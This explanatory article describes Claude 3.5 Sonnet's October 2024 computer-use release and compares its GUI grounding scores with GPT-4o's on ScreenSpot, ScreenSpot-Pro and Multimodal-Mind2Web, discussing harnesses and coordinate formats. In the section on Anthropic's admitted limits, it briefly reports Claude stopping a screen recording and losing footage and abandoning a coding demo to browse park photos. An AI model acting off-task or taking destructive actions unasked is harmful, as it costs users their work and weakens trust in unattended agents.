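# Claude's computer-use release and GPT-4o on GUI grounding tests: what general models could do on a screen, and why the capability was released

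## What is a computer-use agent, and how is its clicking tested?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, choosing one action at a time until it finishes a task. Programs usually exchange data through interfaces written for other programs, but much everyday software offers its users only a graphical user interface (GUI), meaning the windows, buttons, icons and menus on the display. An agent that can work a GUI can in principle use any program a person can. In October 2024 the AI company Anthropic released a version of its model Claude that does this. Papers from the following months compared it with GPT-4o, a general model from its rival OpenAI, on tests of finding the right point on a screen. The two models scored very differently on these tests, which cover only part of an agent's work.

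### One turn of the loop

The model in such an agent works by exchanging messages with an ordinary program that controls the mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's developer guide, *Computer use tool*, gives the example task "Save a picture of a cat to my desktop." The program sends the model this request and a list of available actions, such as clicking, typing, scrolling and taking a screenshot. The model requests a screenshot, and the program sends one. Based on the screenshot, the model decides to open the web browser and returns a short structured message with an action and a location, in the guide's example a left click at the point (512, 742). The program moves the pointer there, clicks, and sends a new screenshot, which the model uses to choose the next action. Developers call this cycle the agent loop. It ends when the model replies in plain text without requesting an action, or when the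 program reaches a preset limit on the number of turns.

Google and OpenAI document variations of the same loop for their own models. Google's current models attach a stated intent to each click ("Click the search box to type the destination"), which helps people work out later whether a wrong click came from a bad plan or poor aim. Claude can now return several actions in one message, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The program has to run them in order and stop at the first failure, because typed text goes wherever the previous click put the cursor. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends that the model write short scripts instead of naming single clicks, but a script that controls the mouse still needs coordinates from a screenshot.

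Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) calls click accuracy "the foundation of any computer use integration". If a click misses a search box, for example, the text typed next doesn't go into the box, and every later step starts from the wrong screen.

### Planning and grounding

Each turn requires two abilities, planning and grounding. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a customer on a car-rental website who wants the cheapest truck. Planning means deciding what to do next, which here is to press the button marked "Find Your Truck". Grounding means turning the description of that action into the place to click.

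The second step, which people hardly notice, was a serious obstacle for models of the time. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model that accepts images, plan tasks on live websites while human helpers carried out the actions it described in text. Together, they completed 51.1% of the tasks. There was still a gap of 20–30% between the researchers' best automatic grounding method and human grounding.

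That method picked an element out of the page's underlying code. The tests given to both Claude and GPT-4o are harder because the model must locate a point in the image without a list of candidates. Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built an agent for this task in *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do*. A general model plans and describes the target element, for instance the heart button under a particular shirt in an online shop. A separate grounding model, UGround, which the researchers trained to output screen coordinates, then finds the point.

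Splitting the work this way makes it possible to tell which part caused a failure. The agent makes a planning error when the planner describes the wrong element, and a grounding error when the description is right but the point is wrong. Gou and colleagues checked a sample of failures by hand and found that planning errors were the majority on every benchmark they examined. On phone and desktop screens, however, many failures were grounding errors. These often involved icons whose meaning is hard to guess from the picture, such as the stylised dollar sign for the payment app Zelle, which suggests that grounding takes some knowledge of software as well as precision.

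### Scoring a click

An item in a grounding test consists of a screenshot, an instruction and a rectangle that a human annotator drew around the target. Write the rectangle's top-left corner as (x₁, y₁) and its bottom-right corner as (x₂, y₂). The model gets the screenshot and the instruction and returns a point (x, y). The prediction counts as correct if

x₁ ≤ x ≤ x₂ and y₁ ≤ y ≤ y₂.

Click accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of items. When a model returns a box instead of a point, graders usually use the centre of the box. A model that clicked at random would score, on average, the share of the image that a target covers, which is about 2% or less on the tests below.

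Under this rule, a click one pixel outside the rectangle scores zero, just like a click in the far corner of the screen. *SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that most wrong answers from its grounding model, also called SeeClick, landed close to the target. *OS-ATLAS* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore reported a second measure for its grounding model, OS-Atlas, which divides the area shared by the predicted box and the true box by the total area they cover together. This measure registers finer errors. Click accuracy is still the usual measure, and it is more natural for an agent because a click either presses the button or does not.

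Models also use different coordinate systems to specify a point. Pixel coordinates count from the top-left corner of the screenshot, with x increasing to the right and y increasing downward, so the centre of a 1920 by 1080 image is (960, 540). Claude and UGround use pixels. Normalised coordinates give the position relative to the image's width and height. SeeClick uses a scale from 0 to 1 with two decimals, which puts the centre at (0.50, 0.50), while OS-Atlas and Google's models use a scale from 0 to 1000, which puts it at (500, 500). To convert Google's coordinates to pixels, a program divides each by 1000, then multiplies x by the width and y by the height. For example, a click at (450, 120) in a 1440 by 900 pixel window becomes (648, 108).

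A tester who misreads the coordinate format can make a good model score badly. The same (450, 120), read as pixels, lands 198 pixels too far to the left. Shrinking the screenshot can lead to a similar mistake. A program that reduces a 3840 by 2160 screen to 1280 by 720 before sending it must multiply the returned coordinates by three, and Anthropic lists clicks that are consistently off in one direction as the symptom of missing this step. A grounding score therefore measures a model together with its harness, the software around the model in a test: the prompt, image size, coordinate format, tools and step limit.

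### ScreenSpot and its successors

Cheng and colleagues published ScreenSpot alongside SeeClick in January 2024, and it became the best-known test of its kind. It has 1,272 instructions for more than 600 screenshots, with 502 instructions for phone screens (iOS and Android), 334 for desktop screens (macOS and Windows) and 436 for web pages. Four computer science graduate students took the screenshots while using phones and computers as usual, drew boxes around elements they often clicked, and wrote an English command for each.

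The commands are short and mostly describe what the element does. The command for the X that closes a window may be just "close". Another, "set an alarm for 7:40", comes with a screenshot of the iPhone clock app and its list of inactive alarms. The model has to work out which control to use, so the grounding test also involves a little planning.

ScreenSpot divides its targets into text targets, which carry a written label, and icon targets, which a model must recognise by their picture alone. The icon group also includes widgets such as to-do lists. Icon targets are usually harder. On phones, SeeClick hit 78.0% of text targets and 52.0% of icon targets; on desktops, it hit 72.2% and 30.0%.

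When Wu and colleagues tested OS-Atlas on ScreenSpot, they found that some of the model's apparent errors were errors in the test. Some instructions were misspelled, nearly duplicated others, or referred to things that weren't in the screenshot. Others had several right answers, but the test accepted only one. Some boxes were in the wrong place. They changed 144 items (11.32%) by replacing questions, rewriting instructions and redrawing boxes, and released the result as ScreenSpot-v2, which also has 1,272 instructions. Web pages needed the most changes, with 63 of 436 items revised.

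The corrected version is better, but later audits have still found problems with this kind of test. *VenusBench-GD* (2025) reports ambiguous instructions and misplaced boxes in recent grounding benchmarks, and cites an estimate from another paper, *UI-Ins*, that about 23.3% of samples in existing grounding datasets have some annotation problem. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) accepts the labels of ScreenSpot-v2 but questions the grading rule, because some clicks outside the box would have done exactly what the instruction asked. For example, two links on a page may lead to the same place. This happens much more often on web pages than elsewhere. A concurrent study, *ConClick*, puts such valid alternatives at no more than 6% of the errors that land on another element.

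Faults on this scale matter a lot when two models score 88% and 90%. They matter much less for the wide gap between Claude and GPT-4o, since both models were tested on the same faulty items.

The way researchers average the results can also change a score. ScreenSpot scores come in six groups, for text and icon targets on each of the three platforms. Gou and colleagues report the plain mean of the six group scores. Wu and colleagues report 84.1% for the larger OS-Atlas model on ScreenSpot-v2, while the plain mean is 82.2%, apparently because they count every item equally. A difference of a point or two is enough to change the order of the top models.

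Li, Meng and colleagues introduced a much harder test in *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025). They objected that ScreenSpot tests easy, everyday software on images cropped from the full screen. Their test has 1,581 instructions, each with its own full-size screenshot, from 23 professional applications such as AutoCAD, Photoshop and MATLAB, plus common operations in Windows, macOS and Linux. People with at least five years' experience of an application recorded the items during their normal work, using a capture tool that ran silently until they pressed a shortcut key. At least two annotators then reviewed each item. Most of the screenshots exceed 1920 by 1080 pixels, and those from people using two monitors span both. According to *GUI-Libra* (2026), the largest images are 5120 by 2880, whereas most of those in ScreenSpot-v2 are below 2560 by 1440.

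The targets are tiny by comparison. Li and colleagues calculate that the average target covers 2.01% of the image in ScreenSpot and 0.07% in ScreenSpot-Pro. To see what that means, put both on a screen of 1920 by 1080, which has 2,073,600 pixels:

- 2.01% of the screen is about 41,700 pixels, a square of roughly 204 pixels a side.
- 0.07% of the screen is about 1,450 pixels, a square of roughly 38 pixels a side.

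The two squares give only a rough scale, because real targets are seldom square and a few very large ones can raise the average. They still show how much precision the harder test demands. SeeClick's two-decimal coordinates move in steps of about 19 pixels across such a screen, so only about two x values fall inside a 38-pixel target.

Shrinking a screenshot makes small targets harder to hit. If a harness reduces a large screenshot to 1280 by 720, the target that covers 0.07% of the screen becomes a square about 25 pixels wide. In Anthropic's example, the same reduction shrinks a 16-pixel checkbox on a 3840 by 2160 display to about 5 pixels wide. The larger OS-Atlas model scored 84.1% on ScreenSpot-v2 but only 18.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which was still the best result of any grounding model Li and colleagues first tried.

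Besides small targets, ScreenSpot-Pro has screens unlike those most grounding models train on, including industrial software and crowded multi-window displays. *GUI-Actor* (2025) therefore treats it as a practical estimate of how well a model handles unfamiliar interfaces. The instructions are also terse. In an error analysis of one grounding model, the *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025) classes 30.7% of the mistakes on ScreenSpot-Pro as "planning omissions", cases where the short instruction left out detail that a planner would normally supply. A low score can therefore result from poor aim or from not knowing which tool, in AutoCAD for example, the instruction refers to.

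Each item in the three tests is a single click on a still image, with no chance to correct a mistake. Measuring whether a model can complete a whole task requires separate tests.

### What "zero-shot" means

Papers on grounding often describe a result as zero-shot, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

*Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025) calls ScreenSpot a standard zero-shot evaluation dataset. Zero-shot here means that the model has not trained on the test itself, though it may have trained on any number of other screens. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose screens for ScreenSpot that were absent from existing training sets. Wu and colleagues, for example, describe OS-Atlas's performance on unfamiliar applications as zero-shot, after training it on more than 13 million screen elements.

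Elsewhere in language-model research, "zero-shot" means that the prompt gives the instruction without any worked examples. One of the desktop tests Gou and colleagues ran was not zero-shot in that sense, because its prompt included five examples chosen for their similarity to the task. A newcomer would probably read much more into the term and assume that nobody had taught the model to find things on screens at all.

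From here on, a model counts as zero-shot only if it has not been trained to locate or click screen elements and its prompt contains no worked examples. SeeClick, UGround and OS-Atlas are therefore not zero-shot on ScreenSpot, even if every item in it was new to them. The label is harder to apply to commercial models, because outsiders cannot inspect the training data and have to rely on what the developer has announced.

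## What did Anthropic release in October 2024, and how had Claude been trained for it?

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could look at a screen, move a cursor, click and type. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called this capability a public beta, meaning an unfinished version open to any developer, and warned that it was "at times cumbersome and error-prone". Developers could use it through Anthropic's API, which lets their own programs send requests to Claude, or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. A few companies had started early, including Replit, which was using Claude to test apps while its coding agent was still building them.

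The upgraded model kept its predecessor's name, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out on release day that only the API identifiers distinguished the two, with the earlier one ending in 20240620 and the new one in 20241022. In *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, Willison (2024) reports that the October model could give coordinates on a screenshot, which earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models could not do. A results table from this period that lists "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" without a date could therefore refer to a model with or without screen training.

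Anthropic supplied the model, but developers had to provide a computer for it to control. Anthropic also published a demonstration program that set up a Linux desktop in an isolated container. Willison started the program with a single command and asked Claude to go to his website and search for pelicans, which it did on the first try.

### Three tools and ten actions

*The Dawn of GUI Agent* (Hu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the definitions of the three tools that came with the beta. The computer tool took screenshots and controlled the mouse and keyboard. The text editor tool viewed, created and changed files. The third ran commands in bash, the standard Linux command line.

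With the last two, Claude could often finish a job without clicking on anything. Willison had it compile a C program and install video software, both ordinary command-line jobs. The instructions that Hu and colleagues reproduce even recommend downloading a PDF and converting it to text instead of reading it on the screen. Claude could use these workarounds in a demonstration but not in a grounding test, so a successful demonstration was weak evidence that it could click accurately.

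The computer tool had ten actions:

- move the pointer to a given point, or report where it is;
- left-click, right-click, middle-click, double-click, or drag to a given point;
- press a key or key combination, or type text;
- take a screenshot.

Only moving and dragging required coordinates. A click pressed the mouse button wherever the pointer already was, so clicking something at (512, 742) took a move to that point and then a left click. In Anthropic's current tool, a click can include coordinates. Coordinates have always been measured in pixels of the screenshot.

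The tool's description also included instructions for Claude to consult a screenshot before pointing at an icon, to place the tip of the cursor in the centre of an element rather than on its edge, and to adjust the position and try again if nothing happened. Aiming for the centre also makes sense on a grounding test, because it leaves the most room for error. A researcher who asks Claude for coordinates in an ordinary prompt instead of using the tool has to write similar instructions or do without them.

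### What Claude saw at each step

Claude received screenshots and nothing else about the state of the screen: no page code and no list of buttons. Hu and colleagues describe its choice of action at step t as a function of three inputs, which in slightly simplified notation is

action(t) = Θ(X, I(t), H(t−1)).

Here Θ is the model, X is the user's instruction, I(t) is the current screenshot, and H(t−1) is the collection of earlier screenshots. At the fourth step, for example, the model has the current image and the three before it. This lets it compare the screen before and after a click and notice if a window failed to open. In a grounding test the collection is empty.

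The formula includes a new screenshot at every step, but Hu and colleagues observed that Claude requested one only when it reasoned that it needed one. Skipping screenshots saves time and money, but it meant Claude sometimes acted on an old picture of the screen.

Because of image resizing, Anthropic advised developers against screenshots larger than the XGA and WXGA display standards. In the demonstration code, Willison found that these are 1024 by 768 and 1280 by 800 pixels. An ordinary 1920 by 1080 monitor has about twice as many pixels as WXGA. Resizing loses some precision even if a program scales the coordinates back correctly. If it halves a 2560 by 1440 screen in each direction, a one-pixel error in Claude's answer becomes a two-pixel error on the real display.

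### The limits Anthropic admitted

Anthropic was fairly frank about what Claude could not do. In the launch announcement, it said that Claude found scrolling, dragging and zooming difficult, though people do them effortlessly, and it told developers to begin with low-risk tasks. *Developing a computer use model*, Anthropic's companion post about the research, listed dragging and zooming among the actions that Claude "can't yet attempt". The tool did have a drag action, though, so presumably the action worked but Claude seldom used it well.

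At release, the tool had no scroll action, so Claude had to use the scrollbar with the mouse or press keys such as Page Down. A scroll action came later, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, according to Anthropic's 2025 developer documentation, *Computer use*. The tool now has 17 actions, including one that captures a small region of the screen at full resolution so that Claude can read tiny text. Anthropic still lists mistaken coordinates as a limitation.

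A more basic problem was that Claude saw the screen as a series of screenshots. Anthropic compared this to a flipbook and noted that Claude could miss short-lived actions or notifications. Claude would not see a message that appeared after one screenshot and disappeared before the next.

Claude also made mistakes while Anthropic's staff were recording their launch demonstrations. It once accidentally clicked to stop a long-running screen recording, and all the footage was lost. A grounding error can cause this kind of loss, though Anthropic did not say whether Claude had missed its target or picked the wrong one. Another time, it broke off a coding demonstration and started looking through photographs of Yellowstone National Park, a lapse that had little to do with clicking accuracy. Willison also saw a planning failure when he gave Claude a Sudoku puzzle. It managed to enter digits in the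 squares, but they were wrong.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said after the release that the model "misclicks" and that people should not leave it running on their computers for minutes at a time without guardrails. On OSWorld, which tests whole tasks, the model completed 14.9%. Most of these weaknesses would not show up in a grounding score. The ScreenSpot grounding test has no scrolling, dragging, vanishing notifications, or long tasks in which a model could get sidetracked.

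### How Anthropic trained Claude to point

Claude could interpret images and call software tools before this work began. Anthropic says it combined the two abilities by training Claude to interpret what was happening on a screen and then use the available tools to carry out tasks.

The part of Claude's training most relevant to grounding was counting pixels. To click on something, Claude works out how many pixels across and down to move the cursor. "Training Claude to count pixels accurately was critical," Anthropic wrote, because without this skill a model has difficulty giving mouse commands. The company compared this to the trouble language models often have counting the A's in "banana". In both cases a model can recognise something and still get a simple quantity wrong, for example by identifying the save button but misjudging its distance from the left edge of the screen.

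"Counting" is probably best read as a description of the task. Anthropic published no evidence about how the network produces its numbers, and its account does not imply that the model goes along the screen pixel by pixel.

Amodei gave a shorter version in an interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Claude had been able to analyse images and answer in text since March 2024. Anthropic then trained it to take screenshots as input and answer with a place to click or keys to press. Amodei said this took "not all that much additional training" and called the result a good example of generalisation. He attributed it to the strength of the underlying model, saying that once a model has learned enough from its general training, it needs only a little more to gain a new skill.

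Anthropic says the training used "just a few pieces of simple software" and gives a calculator and a text editor as examples. Claude had no internet access during this training. Amodei explained that a model's behavior is still changing while it trains, and that it is a bad idea to let such a model affect the real world. The researchers were surprised by how quickly Claude applied the skill to other software. They also saw it correct itself and retry when it met an obstacle.

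Although the amount of training was small, Anthropic says it took a great deal of trial and error to reach the first breakthrough, and that progress was quick afterwards.

### Why the scores are not zero-shot

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a general model that also wrote code and summarised documents. But Anthropic had trained it to locate points on a screen, so its results on ScreenSpot and similar tests are not strictly zero-shot. They are zero-shot only in the looser sense that, as far as anyone outside Anthropic knows, ScreenSpot's screens were new to it.

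The scores are better understood as evidence that Claude's narrow training transferred to unfamiliar software, which makes them quite impressive. About three quarters of ScreenSpot's items show phone screens or web pages. The calculator and text editor Claude practiced on look little like an online shop or an iPhone settings menu. Claude had presumably learned what those look like from its general training, and practice with the simple programs taught it to turn that knowledge into coordinates.

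Anthropic left out details needed to judge how impressive this is. Even "a few pieces of software" could supply many examples, since one calculator window, moved around the desktop and resized, could yield thousands of screenshots in which the position of every button is known. Anthropic named the calculator and the text editor only as examples, so there may have been other programs, and a browser showing saved pages would fit the description without an internet connection. OS-Atlas has a published count of the screen elements it trained on, but nobody outside Anthropic can compare that with Claude's training to tell which model learned more from less data.

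Some indirect support for a specific, added skill comes from Claude's results on other kinds of image. In Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the technical document for the release, the company listed scores for its June and October models next to those OpenAI had reported for GPT-4o:

| Test material | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with images from many subjects (MMMU) | 68.3% | 70.4% | 69.1% |
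| Mathematics with images (MathVista) | 67.7% | 70.7% | 63.8% |
| Science diagrams (AI2D) | 94.7% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 90.8% | 90.8% | 85.7% |
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 95.2% | 94.2% | 92.8% |

Between June and October, Claude gained at most three points on any of these tests, and it lost one on documents. The October model leads GPT-4o on all five, but by at most seven points. The tests involve answering questions about an image without having to locate anything in it. If Claude's new ability to click came from better vision in general, these scores would probably have improved more.

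### What OpenAI had said about GPT-4o

GPT-4o came out five months before Claude's beta. OpenAI's launch post of 13 May, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), presented a single neural network trained on text, images and audio together, and offered it to developers as "a text and vision model". The demonstrations and most of the discussion were about voice. OpenAI didn't announce a tool for controlling a mouse or any training on screens.

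OpenAI gave more detail in August in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's training and safety tests. It lists the main classes of training data as web pages, code and mathematics, and a collection of images, audio and video. The description is very general and does not mention screenshots paired with click positions, or practice at operating software through a display.

In safety tests described in the same report, OpenAI measured what GPT-4o could do by writing commands. To test whether the model could act on its own, OpenAI gave it jobs such as loading a language model onto a rented server. For hacking exercises, it had the tools of a "headless" Linux system, which has no graphical display. One outside evaluator, METR, included some "computer use" among its 86 tasks, but OpenAI does not say in its summary whether that involved a mouse.

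A developer could send GPT-4o a screenshot and ask for coordinates in an ordinary prompt, and this is broadly how researchers tested it. The model would return an answer, though OpenAI had not announced any training for this task.

OpenAI did announce such preparation for a later system. *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) introduced a model that combined GPT-4o's vision with further training on graphical interfaces. The *Operator System Card*, the safety report for the product built on that model, describes a stage of supervised learning, or learning from examples with known right answers, that taught the model to read screens and "accurately click on user interface elements". If GPT-4o had already been able to do this well, OpenAI would have had little reason to add that stage. This is only indirect evidence about GPT-4o, but it fits with Willison's remark that OpenAI's models could not give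 coordinates in October 2024.

Google's Gemini could locate things in images before Claude could. Willison had already written about its ability to return boxes around objects in a picture, and he thought Anthropic might now have caught up. GPT-4o, another prominent general model, lacked this ability.

### What both companies left out

Anthropic has not published the number of training examples, the full list of programs or the method it used. The *Model Card Addendum* describes computer use and how the company tested it, but not how Claude was trained for it. In the interview, Lex Fridman asked Amodei how much and what kind of further training computer use would need. Amodei gave no figures and said the company would keep investing in the same kinds of techniques it already used for code, images and voice.

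Web data almost certainly includes some screenshots, since software manuals and help pages are full of them, but OpenAI has not said whether it filtered them out of GPT-4o's training data or added more. The claim that GPT-4o had no computer-use training therefore rests only on OpenAI not having announced any. If OpenAI had done a small amount with poor results, outsiders could not tell the difference.

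Cheng and colleagues published ScreenSpot in January 2024. That was after GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff, the point at which its general training data ends, which OpenAI gives as October 2023, but before the April 2024 cutoff of both Claude 3.5 Sonnet models. Claude could therefore in principle have seen ScreenSpot's images in its general training. There is no sign that it did, and this would be an unlikely way to learn precise coordinates, but the possibility is a reason to give some extra weight to ScreenSpot-Pro, which was published in 2025, after these models were released.

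## How far apart were Claude and GPT-4o on grounding tests?

In January 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University released UI-TARS, a model trained to operate computers and phones from screenshots. *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the model with many existing ones, including GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude, which it calls "Claude Computer Use". Its tables are the fullest side-by-side comparison of Claude and GPT-4o. The figures below are percentages for the models of that time, published between October 2024 and January 2025.

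| Test | GPT-4o | Claude | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot (everyday screens) | 18.3 | 83.0 | 64.7 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (professional software) | 0.8 | 17.1 | 16.3 |
| – text targets | 1.3 | 23.4 | 22.1 |
| – icon targets | 0.0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Multimodal-Mind2Web, new tasks | 5.7 | 62.7 | 57.0 |
| Multimodal-Mind2Web, new websites | 5.7 | 59.5 | 53.8 |
| Multimodal-Mind2Web, new subject areas | 5.5 | 64.5 | 59.0 |

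Multimodal-Mind2Web replays 1,013 web tasks using saved pages from more than 100 websites. At each step the model has to work out the next action, and the last three rows give element accuracy, the share of steps in which it picked the right element. Planning the wrong action therefore lowers the score as much as failing to locate the right element. The tasks, websites and subject areas labeled "new" are new relative to the dataset's own training set. Claude and GPT-4o are not known to have trained on that set, so for them the three rows are three samples of the web.

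### Reading the table

The gap is widest on ordinary screens. Claude located 83.0% of ScreenSpot's 1,272 targets (about 1,056), while GPT-4o located 18.3% (about 233). Claude was as accurate as good specialist models of late 2024, such as OS-Atlas, which scored 82.5%. GPT-4o was only two points ahead of the older GPT-4, which scored 16.2%.

On ScreenSpot-Pro the gap shrank to 16.3 points because Claude lost most of its accuracy and GPT-4o's was already very low. In relative terms the gap grew, since Claude's score was about 4.5 times GPT-4o's on the easier test and about 21 times on the harder one. The difference in points seems the better guide for anyone who wanted to build an agent, because even Claude missed about five clicks out of six on the harder test, too many to be much use in software like AutoCAD.

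Both models did poorly on small icons. GPT-4o hit none of the 604 icon targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, and Claude hit roughly 43, or about 7%. Claude's icon score was below 5% for programming tools, creative software, engineering software and operating systems, and about 16% for scientific and office programs. Its overall icon score was still higher than that of any grounding model in the original ScreenSpot-Pro tests, the best of which scored 4.0%.

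GPT-4o scored well above chance on both tests. Random clicks would hit about one ScreenSpot target in fifty, and GPT-4o hit nearly one in five. Even its 0.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro is more than ten times the rate expected by chance.

The Multimodal-Mind2Web results suggest that GPT-4o's weakness was in finding the right element on the screen. Qin and colleagues also list an operation score, which measures whether the model chose the right kind of action and the right text to type. GPT-4o scored 77.2, 79.0 and 86.4 on the three samples, and Claude scored 84.7, 79.6 and 85.4. These scores are close, whereas the models were more than 50 points apart on choosing which element to act on. The operation score probably overstates ability, since a model that answers "click" will often be right about the kind of action, but this applies equally to both models.

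### Where the figures came from

Published benchmark tables often mix new measurements with numbers copied from older papers. Readers can mistake the copied numbers for independent confirmation, so the figures are best taken one at a time.

**GPT-4o, 18.3 on ScreenSpot.** This figure has a clear origin. Gou and colleagues published it in October 2024 with their grounding model UGround. They credit three other rows of their table to the original ScreenSpot paper but not this one, and that paper came out four months before GPT-4o. The measurement must be their own. They also give the six group scores:

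| | Text targets | Icon targets |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 20.2 | 24.9 |
| Desktop | 21.1 | 23.6 |
| Web | 12.2 | 7.8 |

The plain mean of the six numbers is 18.3. Counting every item equally would give a result between about 16 and 20, so the averaging method makes little difference. The later paper, *UI-TARS*, repeats all six numbers unchanged, which means that Qin and colleagues copied them and did not measure again.

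GPT-4o did slightly worse on text than on icons on both phones and desktops, whereas trained grounding models nearly always do better on text. This may be because the icon group also contains widgets, some of them large. When a model locates targets imprecisely, a target's size may matter more than whether it has a label.

Claude's score of 83.0 on ScreenSpot is the most quoted number in the comparison and the hardest to check. Qin and colleagues give only the average, with dashes in place of the six group scores. The reference beside the number is to Anthropic's post on developing the model, which includes a score for OSWorld, a test of whole tasks, but none for ScreenSpot.

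Two other rows in the same table give only an average. Gemini 2.0, in the form of Google's browser agent Project Mariner, scored 84.0, and CogAgent-9B-20241220, a screen-operating model from December 2024, scored 85.4. Qin and colleagues probably took all three averages from other people's announcements. If they had run the systems themselves, they would presumably have printed the group scores, as they did for their own models.

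The 83.0 may come from the CogAgent project. Its description, which the software directory Ecosyste.ms reproduces, mentions a technical blog post that compared the new CogAgent model on ScreenSpot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The description does not include the scores, and the published papers do not establish who first measured the 83.0, with what prompt, or on how many items.

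Claude's 83.0 on ScreenSpot is still believable because it fits with Claude's 17.1 on the harder ScreenSpot-Pro. OS-Atlas had a very similar pair of scores, 82.5 on ScreenSpot and 18.9 on ScreenSpot-Pro.

**GPT-4o scored 0.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro.** Li and colleagues, who made the test, measured this themselves and published results for each application. Their percentages for text targets imply that GPT-4o hit exactly 13 of the 1,581 targets, all of them text. That is 0.82%, though their text gives 0.9% in one place. When they translated the instructions into Chinese, most models did worse but GPT-4o improved slightly. They considered the scores too low for the change to mean anything. With 13 hits, a few lucky clicks would change the score noticeably in relative terms, but would not bring it anywhere near 17%.

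*UI-TARS* reports a score of 17.1 for Claude on ScreenSpot-Pro. It includes a full breakdown by type of software, which shows that somebody ran the test, but Qin and colleagues do not say whether they did. Li and colleagues' published tables have no row for Claude, though the score may have come from the public leaderboard they also keep.

Claude's listed score of 3.7% on icons in engineering software doesn't quite fit ScreenSpot-Pro as published. The test has 64 of these icon targets, so two hits would score 3.1% and three would score 4.7%. Every other score in the same column matches a whole number of hits. Whoever ran Claude may have averaged several runs, left out items that Claude failed to answer, or used an earlier edition of the test. None of these would be improper, but nobody can repeat the measurement without a description of the procedure.

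Later papers have repeated both ScreenSpot-Pro scores. *Generalist Scanner Meets Specialist Locator* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the same 0.8 for GPT-4o and 17.1 for Claude eight months later, with the same scores for text and icons. Only the averages for office software differ. GPT-4o's drops from 0.9 to 0.6 because the new figure is the plain mean of its text and icon scores, not an average weighted by the number of items. A reader who found the two papers separately might mistake the repeated scores for a second test.

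For the Multimodal-Mind2Web scores, Qin and colleagues say they followed the original benchmark's settings and metrics. They do not say who ran GPT-4o and Claude, or how they turned a click into a choice of element. These scores are more informative than the lone 83.0 figure because each row has three samples and three measures that are consistent with each other, but they all come from one table.

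GPT-4o's scores on the two grounding tests are therefore well documented, but nobody has described how the numbers for Claude were measured.

### How far the test set-up can move a score

A second team, Hui, Li and colleagues (2025), measured GPT-4o on the desktop part of ScreenSpot and got a rather different result. Their paper, *WinClick*, introduced a small grounding model for Windows. Some of its other baselines come from the original ScreenSpot paper, but the GPT-4o result cannot, because GPT-4o was released after that paper.

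| GPT-4o on ScreenSpot desktop items | Text targets | Icon targets |
|---|---|---|
| Gou and colleagues | 21.1 | 23.6 |
| Hui and colleagues | 35.5 | 12.9 |

The text score is 14.4 points higher and the icon score is 10.7 points lower. About 140 of the 334 desktop items are icons, so the differences amount to around 28 clicks on text and 15 on icons. Differences that large on the same items are unlikely to be due to chance. The prompt, the image size, the coordinate format and the version of GPT-4o could all have contributed.

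The two runs disagree about whether text or icons are harder for GPT-4o. In Gou and colleagues' breakdown, it scored slightly higher on icons than on text, an odd result that may reflect their harness more than the model. Much of the disagreement cancels out across all the desktop items, where the two results are about 22% and 26%.

Coordinate format is the riskiest part of a harness, because one mistake there can make every answer wrong. Li and colleagues say they handled the models' different output formats to compare them fairly. More recent testers often specify the format in the prompt. The *GUI-CC* (2026) prompt for GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, defines coordinates as absolute pixels in the screenshot, with (0,0) at the top-left corner. It also defines scroll direction as the movement of the finger, so "up" reveals what is further down the page. A model that took "up" in the other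 sense would get every scrolling step wrong even if it read every screen correctly.

A 2026 test indicates that models can click accurately when their coordinates are read in the right format. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked clicks on 970 Android screenshots and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored above 96%. Claude and Google's models normally use different coordinate systems, and at least one would have scored badly if each had used its own system but the testers had read both the same way. The testers must therefore have matched the format to each model or got each model to use the format they wanted.

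Older results for general models deserve more suspicion. Qin and colleagues list Gemini 2.0 (Project Mariner) at 84.0 on ScreenSpot, about level with Claude. *Generalist Scanner Meets Specialist Locator* lists Gemini 2.0 Flash at 2.0 on ScreenSpot-Pro, close to GPT-4o. These are different Gemini systems, and ScreenSpot-Pro is much harder, but Claude's score fell only to 17.1 on it. Project Mariner may have had screen training that Flash lacked, or the harness may have misread some of Gemini's coordinates, but we can't tell which from the published scores.

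The image a model receives matters almost as much. In Li and colleagues' ReGround method, the larger OS-Atlas model makes a first guess on the whole screenshot, then answers again from a crop of the area around that guess. This raised its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 18.9% to 40.2% without further training. Crop size also made a large difference, with accuracy at 25.1% for 512 by 512 pixels and 40.2% for 1024 by 1024. Qin and colleagues also report that their own model improved significantly on ScreenSpot-Pro with larger images.

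Claude's score of 17.1 looks like a lower bound. Most ScreenSpot-Pro images are far bigger than the size Anthropic recommended for Claude, so if the testers sent each screenshot whole, the small icons probably shrank before reaching the model. Cropping the images first could well have raised the score. Sharper images might have helped GPT-4o too, but less, since it hit only 18.3% of the much larger targets in ScreenSpot.

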